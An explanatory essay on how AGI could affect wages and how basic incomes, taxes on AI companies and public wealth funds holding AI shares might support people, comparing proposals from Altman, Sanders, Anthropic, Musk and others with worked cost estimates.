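Here Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and K/L is capital per worker, measured so that one unit of capital does as much as one worker on any task both can do. When machines can do 90% of tasks, the economy needs nine units of capital per worker to keep labour scarce. At 99%, it needs 99. Building more machines helps workers in this model, because the automated tasks are worth little without the human ones. Workers lose when the share of tasks machines can do grows faster than companies can build the machines to do them.

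Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start growing again around year nine |

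Wages fall by about 64% in the collapse, according to a rough calculation from the starting values. In the AGI scenarios, they then stay at that level while output grows by 18% a year.

If people always keep some tasks, however, fast automation can be very good for them. Putting the paper's values into its formula for long-run wages gives growth of 2% a year when machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks annually, and 18% when they take over 9%. At faster rates of automation, capital can't grow quickly enough to keep up. Wage growth drops to 6% when machines take over 15% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages collapse when they take over more than 18%. The best rate of automation for workers in this model is therefore well above today's, but twice that best rate would eliminate the gain.

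Several other conditions change the result. Societies could reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. AI that speeds up research raises the return to all inputs, including labour. A fixed supply of something essential, such as a mineral, holds down wages because it limits how much capital is worth building. Average wages can also hide a split in which a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most workers lose.

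Autor and Kausik (2026) are more optimistic in *Resolving the automation paradox*. The average wage equals labour's share of output multiplied by output per worker. If labour's share falls from 60% to 50% while output per worker rises by half, the average wage rises by 25%. They estimate that each 1% fall in labour's share has raised American wages by about 2.4%, and that this effect accounts for 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

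Their result is good evidence about ordinary automation but much weaker evidence about AGI. In their American data, workers and capital were slightly harder to substitute for each other than in the standard neutral case, whereas Korinek assumes AGI can substitute perfectly for workers. They also assume competition, and would expect wages to fall too if labour's share fell because companies used market power. That gives workers a reason to prefer several AI companies to one, even though competition doesn't guarantee them a good wage.

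Between these extremes, AI may replace workers only partly. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10% more AI capital raises output by about 1.4% and wages by about 0.35%, so workers earn more but receive a smaller share of output. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) separates workers whom AI replaces from those whose work complements it. Suppose replaceable workers start with half of all income, spending on AI reaches 20% of output, and complementary workers receive 60% of that spending. The replaceable workers' share then falls by 12 points to 38%, and output has to grow by almost a third to bring their income back to its original level.

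Libertarian critics often answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) cites 300 years of labour-saving machines that did not reduce the total number of jobs, and predicts that people will keep paying for human company. Comparative advantage means that people could find something to do, but it doesn't set a minimum for what the work pays. A hairdresser whose customers like to chat may do well, but only if enough of those customers still have incomes.

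### Jobs in 2026

"Canaries in the Coal Mine" is a Stanford study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Its August 2026 update put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment.

These findings are compatible. If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer becomes a shop assistant instead, employment in exposed jobs is lower but unemployment is no higher. She may earn much less, which the unemployment rate would not show.

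In Sweden, researchers at Örebro University, the institute Ratio and elsewhere compared young people's jobs within the same companies. Dagens PS's *Sociologen* reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by up to 5.5% in early 2025, relative to less exposed ones. Because the comparison was within companies, a bad year for exposed industries is a less likely explanation. But in November 2026 the news agency TT still found no broad effect of AI on Swedish employment.

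In Semafor's *Debatable*, the economist Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute cited early evidence from Anthropic that hiring of young workers had slowed in occupations exposed to AI, but unemployment in those occupations had not risen. American unemployment was 4.3% when he wrote. Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's employment agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and create a similar number, according to Mureithi (2026) in *AI, the Future of Work*.

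The evidence so far is consistent with AI making it harder for some young people to start a career. It does not show that paid work is disappearing, and no labour market has yet had to adjust to an AI that can do most jobs.

### What a basic income would cost

The Basic Income Earth Network, a charity that promotes research and debate on the idea, defines a basic income as a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test or work requirement. Billionaires and children would both receive it. Unemployment benefit, by contrast, stops when someone finds a job.

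Paying $1,000 a month to about 340 million US residents would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so the payment would use nearly four-fifths of its revenue, leaving the rest for pensions, health care, the army and everything else. Bourne estimates the cost at $3.7 trillion, half of the federal budget, which would be enough to pay about 308 million people.

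The gross cost overstates how much better off recipients would be, because many would pay the money back in tax. A flat tax of about 16% on Americans' personal income, which is roughly $26 trillion a year, would raise $4.1 trillion. Someone with an income of $75,000 would pay $12,000 in tax and receive the same amount. Someone with no income would gain the full $12,000, while someone with $300,000 would pay $48,000 and end up $36,000 worse off.

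A government could save money by abolishing other benefits, but this could hurt the people a basic income is meant to help. The average retired American worker gets about $2,000 a month from Social Security, so replacing that with a basic income of $1,000 would halve their public income.

AGI would also reduce the tax revenue that now pays for benefits. About a third of federal revenue comes from payroll taxes and about half from individual income taxes, much of it on wages. The Swiss tax lawyer Xavier Oberson, whose views Schneider describes in *Kommt das Grundeinkommen dank KI?*, expects that mass job losses would leave a government with lower social contributions, less sales tax because people without wages buy less, and more unemployed people to support.

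Rapid growth could solve much of this. A bill of $4.1 trillion is about 13% of American output today. If output grew by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, it would be about seven times as large after 12 years, and the same payment would take less than 2% of it. The early years would be the hardest, because wages might already have fallen before output had grown much. If the payment stayed at $1,000, recipients would also fall further behind the people who owned the machines as the economy grew.

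### What trials can tell us

In the largest recent American test of basic income, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave about 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of about 2,000 people $50 a month. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) summarizes the main findings. Recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, or about 70 hours a year. More than half of their extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. Their physical health did not improve significantly, and some gains in wellbeing faded after the first year.

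Other trials have had somewhat better results. The economist Nancy Folbre, interviewed by Polychroniou in *Backing for UBI Is Growing*, says that privately funded experiments found that payments of $500 to $1,000 a month slightly reduced employment and significantly improved health, especially for children. The OpenResearch trial is a reason to be careful about promising better health, but also good evidence that a modest payment doesn't make most people stop working.

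Alaska comes closer to a permanent universal income. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil money. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had followed similar trends before the payments began. They found no fall in overall employment, though part-time work rose by about 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that people spent the dividend in local shops and restaurants, which hired more workers.

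Neither case tests an economy without jobs:

- Recipients could still find work. The trials measured whether people chose to work less, while AGI might leave them without a job worth having.
- The payments added to wages. A year of OpenResearch payments came to $12,000, and Alaska's dividend would not cover two months' rent in many cities.
- Donors paid for the trial and oil for the dividend, so neither shows what happens when a government raises trillions of dollars from AI companies.
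- Local spending created jobs for Alaskans. In an economy run by machines, the same spending might create demand for more machines.

A trial with 1,000 people can't show what would happen to rents if every tenant in a city had an extra $1,000 a month.

### What AI leaders and ministers propose

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei treats basic income as a last resort. He would begin with better data on lost jobs and incentives to keep people employed, such as tax breaks for companies that avoid layoffs and insurance for workers who have to take lower pay. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would support mechanisms such as a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains.

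Anthropic's companion page, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ties the response to unemployment. At about 5%, the company proposes training grants and wage insurance, and at 10% expanded unemployment benefits. Basic income appears only at "unprecedented" levels. Waiting for unemployment to rise that far would be risky, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages collapse even though everyone who wants a job has one. Anthropic does say that governments should also watch wages and labour's share of income.

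Elon Musk wants much more, and sooner. In April 2026 he called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheque, and argued that AI would produce so many goods that the extra money would not cause inflation. The economist Sanjeev Sanyal, quoted in Pavithran's *'Best way' to handle mass AI layoffs?*, replied that the plan would bankrupt any government that tried it.

Musk's argument can work, but only after the boom he predicts. If the government funded a $1,000 payment by creating money instead of through taxes, it would add about 18% a year to a money supply of roughly $23 trillion. Prices would hold steady if output grew at about the same rate, as it does in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. With today's growth of around 2%, the same payments would cause severe inflation. Even in a boom, rents could rise in places such as central London, where the supply of land is fixed.

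Sam Altman helped fund the OpenResearch trial but now doubts that cash is enough. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that in a May interview he preferred public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", in which each person would get a share of AI computing capacity. A fixed payment protects people from poverty but doesn't grow with the economy, as a share would. However, a share of computing capacity could lose value as chips became plentiful. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first and then, perhaps after a long adjustment, no more than other capital.

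Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump said in June he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public, but did not commit to a UBI. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI Dividend" that would begin automatically when economic indicators crossed set levels. Government stakes in frontier companies and a tax on AI use would pay for it. Bourne thinks it is too early to design such a costly programme for a crisis that may never come. An automatic trigger partly answers that objection because it costs little if the crisis doesn't arrive, but a later legislature could repeal it just when the payments were due.

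Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in March that an unconditional basic income could become "part of the solution", but that people would also need meaningful things to do, according to ZDFheute's *Wildberger warnt vor großen Jobverlusten durch KI*. *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026) reports that by October he had dropped the term because of its political associations, but still wanted to examine the concept and tax revenue from AI. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said the question deserves serious consideration, according to Mureithi. Wildberger says Merz agrees with him that growth has to come before the spending.

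The American sociologist Allison Pugh objects to the kind of society a UBI might support. She told the German newspaper Tagesspiegel that work could become a luxury for a technical elite, and that people lose dignity if AI replaces all work. She suggests that the state guarantee health care, housing and education to everyone, employed or not. Such services would protect people from rising rents better than a fixed payment, but would give them less choice. The services would also need funding, so the state would still have to decide whom to tax.

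### Many owners and a tax base that can move

With many AI companies, no single owner could deny the public support, but each could try to pay its taxes somewhere else. Suppose a company makes $8 billion of profit from sales to German customers. At a 30% tax rate, Germany would collect $2.4 billion. If the company reported three-quarters of that profit in a low-tax country, Germany would collect $600 million.

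In cash.ch's *Deutscher Digitalminister will KI-Umsätze in Deutschland besteuern*, Wildberger's answer is that companies should pay tax in Germany on value created there. In this example, a 5% tax on sales to German customers would raise $1 billion wherever the company reported its profit, and customers are much harder to move than profits or data centres.

Competition may also leave little profit to tax. If rivals pushed the company's profit down to $500 million, a $1 billion sales tax would be twice that, and the company would have to raise its prices. German customers would then pay for much of their own basic income. This could still help people on low incomes, who buy less than the rich but would receive the same payment.

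Oberson suggests taxing the wages a company saves when it replaces staff with AI, or taxing the technology itself. A tax on saved wages would not apply to a new company that had never employed anyone, giving it an advantage over older firms. A tax on AI use would treat both alike, but might push customers towards open-weight models they could run at home or abroad.

Countries without large AI companies or valuable resources would have the least to tax. Paying $1,000 a month to everyone in the world would cost nearly $100 trillion a year, about four-fifths of world output. Even if AGI made that affordable, American voters might not want to share the tax revenue from AI with people in Kenya or Bangladesh whose jobs it had replaced.

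### One developer or a state

A single dominant developer would have large, easily found profits, so a government strong enough to tax it could raise a great deal. But that government might depend on the developer for defence and administration, which could let the company bargain for a low tax rate. Mureithi warns that a guaranteed payment could win public acceptance for AI companies while a few people kept the ownership and the gains from automation.

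State ownership would remove the need to tax the developer, but a government that no longer depended on workers' taxes would also have less reason to support them. Autor and Kausik compare an economy with a low labour share to one that depends on minerals. Many mineral-dependent countries have monarchs or small ruling groups, wide disparities in wealth and poor records of democratic freedom. The exception they give is Norway, a democracy that saves its oil profits in a fund for its citizens. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that a country should secure its citizens' claims to the money before it arrives.

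Bryson (2025), in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, sees a weakness in any income that depends on someone else's decision to pay it. Workers have some security because other people depend on them, but a government that runs short of money can "cut off the spigot" of basic income payments. Folbre adds that rulers could use a basic income to buy off dissent or tighten their control over the population. Someone with enough power could also add conditions to the payments, such as staying away from protests.

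Even a democracy can easily reduce a popular payment, as Alaska did in 2016. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and each resident received $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. In 2018, voters elected Mike Dunleavy as governor after he promised full payments. Citizens of a state without free elections could not vote in a new leader to restore the payments.

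The best argument for setting up payments early is that people still have leverage as workers. They could use it to put the payment in a constitution, or to demand assets in their own names instead of a payment that depends on a yearly budget decision. Kirsten Herrmann, of the German organisation Mein Grundeinkommen, wants a basic income in place before a labour-market crisis, according to Mureithi.

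### Under a singleton

A singleton, whether a world government or a machine, would face no tax competition, since no company could move beyond its reach. It could also afford a generous basic income. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, paying $12,000 a year to each of today's eight billion people would take less than 1% of output.

Whether the payments continued would depend on the singleton's aims and on any limits its founders had built in. In a democratic world republic, people might be able to defend their income through courts and elections. If a machine held power and could not be replaced, nobody could force it to resume payments it had decided to stop. Shares, land and savings would be no safer, because the machine would also decide whose property to recognise.

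## Public shares in AI companies as a response

Where courts still protect property, people could own part of the AI companies instead of depending on a payment that politicians can cut in any year. *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, by Hill and Menke, reports that Sam Altman, President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, have all proposed a national fund holding AI shares. This would be a public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, which is publicly owned and uses its investment returns for public spending or payments to citizens.

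### How shares differ from taxes and cash

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion but makes no profit, because it spends all its income on chips. A 30% tax on its profits would raise nothing. A 10% public stake would be worth $100 billion immediately, because investors expect large profits later. If the company's value then rose tenfold, the stake would be worth $1 trillion without a new law. A stake also covers profits from every country, so the company can't shrink the public's share by reporting profits in low-tax countries.

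The public might have to wait longer for cash, though. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so a fund that wanted to pay citizens every year might have to sell shares. If it sold 4% of its remaining shares each year, it would have half left after 17 years. Those shares could still be worth more than the original holding if the price had more than doubled, but the fund would have lost half its votes.

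Unlike a tax, shares can give the public votes in a company, but they don't always bring much power. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders direct a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A public fund that received half of the other votes would have just under 25% of the total on those matters.

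Citizens could also hold the shares themselves. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and ownership soon became very concentrated. A fund that holds the shares for citizens can prevent such sales, but citizens then depend on its managers.

### The proposals compared

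The plans differ most in who would control the shares. The table includes two older ideas, the Windfall Clause and open global investment, which would reach people outside the United States.

| Proposal | Who gives, and how much | Who has control | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Undecided | Undecided | Every citizen |
| Altman's reported plan | Leading AI companies, 5% of their shares each | A government-run fund | The American public |
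| Sanders's bill | Companies with $200 million a year in AI sales, 50% of their shares | A federal commission | Americans, through payments and services |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, 5% of its shares and perhaps more | Anthropic | Nonprofits or groups it chooses |
| Musk's promise | Elon Musk, one SpaceX share per child | Not announced | American children |
| Universal basic share | Business owners worldwide, part of their profits | International organisations | Ordinary people everywhere |
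| Universal basic compute | Undecided, a slice of AI computing capacity each | Each recipient | Everyone |
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign, part of any enormous profit | Depends on the contract | Humanity |
| Open global investment | Nobody, since investors buy their shares | Shareholders, under a government's rules | Investors, and governments that tax them |

### Altman's 5% and Sanders's 50%

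OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund on 6 April 2026 in a 13-page policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Altman called the paper a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The fund would invest in a range of assets and could pay the returns directly to people, including those with no investments of their own. OpenAI left policymakers and companies to work out where the money would come from.

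A more specific plan emerged in July, when the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted leading AI companies to give 5% of their shares to a US fund (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Hill and Menke list six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) and value 5% of them at about $800 billion.

Sanders would take a share ten times as large, 50%, and use the voting rights that come with it. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the official summary of his June 2026 bill, describes a one-time tax that companies would pay in shares within 90 days. Companies that also have other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from their AI business, so that the public owned half of only the AI business. A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if people in the United States continued to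 run it or if most of its shareholders stayed the same.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress. No more than four could come from one party, and labour, AI safety, privacy and public safety would each have one seat. The commissioners could vote the fund's shares to block decisions they thought would hurt Americans.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that companies would bear the losses if their value fell. This is only partly true. Although the government would not have paid for the shares, payments to citizens would fall by half if the shares lost half their value.

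The sales threshold creates a worse problem. A company would owe nothing with $199 million of AI sales but lose half its shares with $200 million. If the company was worth $10 billion, that extra $1 million of sales would cost its owners $5 billion. Investors in a new company would also know from the start that they would lose half of it if it succeeded, which would discourage competitors that might challenge the current leaders.

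### What Anthropic and Musk have promised

Anthropic announced its own fund on 18 October 2026 and committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Those shares were worth about $75 billion at the price in November's stock market listing. The company says that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations", such as workers who lose their jobs to AI, but that it will not use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

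The board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. The wording can be read in two ways. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous step, a tenfold rise in value would allow five additions, and the fund could own up to 15%. If each is measured from the baseline, the same tenfold rise would allow 18 additions, and the fund could own up to 41%.

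Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the company's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares. They own about 10% of the company, so their donations would come to about 8% of it. The public benefit fund adds 5%, and a programme that matches employees' donations presumably supplies most of the rest.

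Anthropic owns all of this fund, which is a limited liability company, so the public would have no stake in it. Anthropic chooses who receives the money and when. According to Boston 25 News, a private American foundation has to distribute about 5% of its assets every year, while a company like this one has no such duty and can disclose less. But it can also pay individuals directly, which an ordinary charity would find harder. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, described the announcement as "more of an intention to do things in the future".

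The next day Elon Musk, who had told Anthropic to give its shares directly to the public, promised one share of SpaceX to every child in America in 2027. The National estimates the cost at $10.7 billion, based on 73 million children and a share price of about $146. If the price rose by 10% a year, a newborn's share would be worth about $810 at age 18. Musk called the gift "the first of many", but he gave no details and made no binding commitment.

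### Computing power instead of shares

Altman has suggested that people could use their universal basic compute, sell it or give it away. Someone starting a business might run AI agents on it. People with no use for it could sell it to a company for cash, and the amount they received would depend on the rental price of chips.

If a specialised chip rents for $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year, giving every American $12,000 worth of computing would take about 230 million chips. Offering that many for rent at once would push the price down, and the chips would need electricity and have to be replaced every few years. Recipients would still depend on whoever ran the data centres. A share in a company avoids some of these problems because its managers can replace old chips or move into a different business.

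### What each person would receive

Dividing $800 billion among about 340 million US residents would give each a single payment of about $2,350. To make the money last, the fund would have to pay out only part of it each year. The table shows what different funds could pay at 4% a year, except for Sanders's fund, which uses the 5% set in the bill.

| Fund | Value | Yearly payment per US resident |
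|---|---|---|
| 5% of the six companies | $800 billion | $94 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | About $1,030 |
| Every share in the six companies | $16 trillion | About $1,880 |
| Fund large enough for $1,000 a month | $102 trillion | $12,000 |

At today's prices, even owning all of the six companies would provide less than a sixth of that basic income. Sanders's bill covers many more businesses, but his fund would be worth less than half as much as the six companies, probably because the bill would leave out the parts of those businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

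Growth could raise these payments. To pay everyone $12,000 a year, the $7 trillion fund, with its 5% payout, would have to grow about 12-fold, and the $800 billion fund, with its 4% payout, about 128-fold. If share prices rose by 18% a year after payouts, the rate at which output grows in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the larger fund could pay that much in about 15 years and the smaller in about 29. People who lost their wages early in that period would need another source of income.

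Hill and Menke expect Altman's fund to eventually sell all its shares. If it sold a tenth of the original shares each year while the price rose by 10% annually, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years. Each American would receive about $260 in the first year and $610 in the last, after which the payments would stop.

A fund big enough to replace wages is possible in a small, rich country. Zuckerman (2026) reports in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 per citizen. Paying out 4% of that each year would give each citizen over $15,000. But Norway saved oil money for decades to build its fund, and the United States would need a similar fund for about 60 times as many people.

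### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

The United States has no public wealth fund for AI shares. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but Schena's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) reports little progress by July 2026. According to the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, the White House realised that a fund would need an act of Congress and started buying stakes in individual companies instead. The institute, which opposes these deals, counts 41 companies, but 22 of the deals were still only announcements in November.

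Intel is the largest of these investments. The government still has no known stake in a leading American developer of AI models, though CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported at the start of December that Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia. Schena notes that income from the existing stakes goes to the government, with no rule that it be used to help workers or pay citizens.

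Congress has not passed Sanders's bill, which Roll Call (2026) considered unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, though he could introduce it again. OpenAI has followed up its April paper with grants to 14 outside policy projects, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), but it has not created a fund. Anthropic's and Musk's promises are the most concrete, but neither gives the public an enforceable right to payment.

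### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it regulates the company strictly. If a safety rule cut the companies' value by 10%, Altman's fund would lose $80 billion. Sanders's would lose $700 billion, and everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $100, so voters as well as officials might oppose the rule. The federal government already has this conflict because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, but a large public stake would make it much stronger.

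Government ownership can also distort competition. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who would get a military contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. Equal stakes in all the leading companies would remove the reason to favour one over another. But the government would still gain if they all kept their prices high, and lose if a newcomer took their customers.

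Norway largely avoids both problems by investing its fund only abroad. The United States could not do that and still own shares in American AI companies. Kalash would instead keep the shares in a separate fund, away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, and limit or suspend their voting rights. Any board members would be independent, with a narrow financial duty. Courts, competition authorities and safety regulators would treat the companies as before.

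Those rules would remove the power Sanders most wants the public to have, which is to restrain companies through its votes. Kalash wants the fund to be passive, which seems safer. A safety law can bind a company whether or not the public owns shares in it, and under Sanders's bill a president who chose loyal commissioners could use half the votes in every large AI company for his own purposes.

### Whether companies are buying protection

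AI companies may offer the public shares to avoid losing more later. In a June 2026 survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans supported making companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Suppose a company sees a one-in-five chance of a law that would cost it 40% of its value. Its expected loss is 8%, so it would be better off giving away 5% to prevent the law. Kalash calls a small state stake "political insurance", and Zuckerman suspects that the companies also want protection from Chinese competitors and help if they fail to make a profit.

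The companies may have mixed motives for offering a stake, but it could benefit the public even if they do it out of self-interest. What they get in return matters more. Kalash wants the terms to rule out any exemption from competition law, safety rules or liability, and any promise of a bailout. Sanders's bill partly does this by forbidding the fund to bail out AI companies. A tax that every company has to pay also earns less favour from the government than a voluntary gift, because no company can claim that it is owed something for obeying the law.

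### If the value moves to other companies

A fund that holds today's leading AI companies could end up with the wrong ones. Hill and Menke list AIG, AT&T, Citigroup, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Pfizer as former leaders whose shares did worse than the broad market over the past ten years. Cheap open-weight models add another risk, because customers such as hospitals, banks and factories might keep most of the gains from AGI while its developers earned very little.

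An index fund, which buys shares in every company on a broad list, gives better protection than a fund holding only AI developers if value moves from the developers to other companies. Suppose the developers make up a third of the list and lose half their value to other companies on it. The index fund's total stays the same, while the developer fund loses half its money. An American index fund would still miss value that moved to Chinese companies, so a worldwide one would give more protection.

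Hill and Menke propose that the United States borrow to build an index fund. The government would sell an extra $200 billion of bonds every month for ten years and invest the $24 trillion in broad American share indexes. They assume shares would return 10% a year and expect the fund to reach $45 trillion, leaving $21 trillion after the government repaid what it borrowed. The government could then spend about $2.1 trillion a year indefinitely.

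The plan would gain about half as much as its proponents suggest. Monthly investments of $200 billion would grow to about $40 trillion over a decade at 10% a year, but the government would owe about $30 trillion with interest of 4.5%, leaving about $10 trillion. American shares returned roughly nothing between 2000 and 2009. In another decade like that, the fund would hold about $24 trillion of shares against $30 trillion of debt. Broad investment is still a good idea, but borrowing to pay for it could add a large loss to the budget just as AI was reducing tax revenue.

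### People outside the United States

Sanders justifies public ownership by saying that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, but his fund would pay only Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. If the payout were split among all 8.3 billion people, each would receive about $42 a year, or less than $4 under Altman's plan.

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, AI companies would sign a binding contract to donate part of any extremely large future profit for the benefit of humanity. In one illustrative schedule, a company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

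World output is about $120 trillion a year. A company that made a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of that output, would owe about $251 billion, or roughly $30 for every person. Signing early would cost little, because nobody knows which company will earn that much. If a company thought it had a 1% chance of doing so, its expected cost would be about $2.5 billion.

No leading developer is known to have signed. A similar promise at OpenAI proved easy to change. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned the rest to its nonprofit. When it restructured in 2025, it dropped the caps and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the shares instead.

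Bostrom's open global investment model would instead let people everywhere buy shares in AGI companies. It would encourage foreigners to invest, including citizens and governments of rival states, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. He hopes that powerful people around the world would then protect the companies' property rights, and that rival states would feel less need to race or sabotage them. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose punitive taxes, which would rule out a plan like Sanders's.

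Bostrom argues that public ownership of shares in AI companies would be more equal worldwide than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of humanity. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally, and he estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The difference is small, and shares in AGI companies might be more concentrated than shares in general.

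A bigger weakness is that investors have to pay. Anthropic's shares sold for $83 in November, about four weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day. The market price also already includes the profits that investors expect, so people who buy at that price become richer only if AGI turns out to be more valuable than expected. Bostrom suggests that charities and governments could buy shares for the poor, but someone still has to provide the money.

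In Mint, the economist Kaushik Basu proposes a tax-funded "universal basic share", which would give ordinary people part of the world economy's profits. He thinks a basic income could end poverty but still leave the very rich with enough power to threaten democracy. If companies worldwide made $10 trillion in profit and a tenth of it went into the scheme, everyone would receive about $120 a year.

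Basu accepts that a country adopting the scheme alone could suffer a devastating flight of capital, so he wants an international agreement and cites the World Trade Organization as a precedent. But countries that follow trade rules get access to foreign markets in return. Under Basu's scheme, the United States would pay in far more than it received, because it has most of the leading AI companies but only 4% of the world's people.
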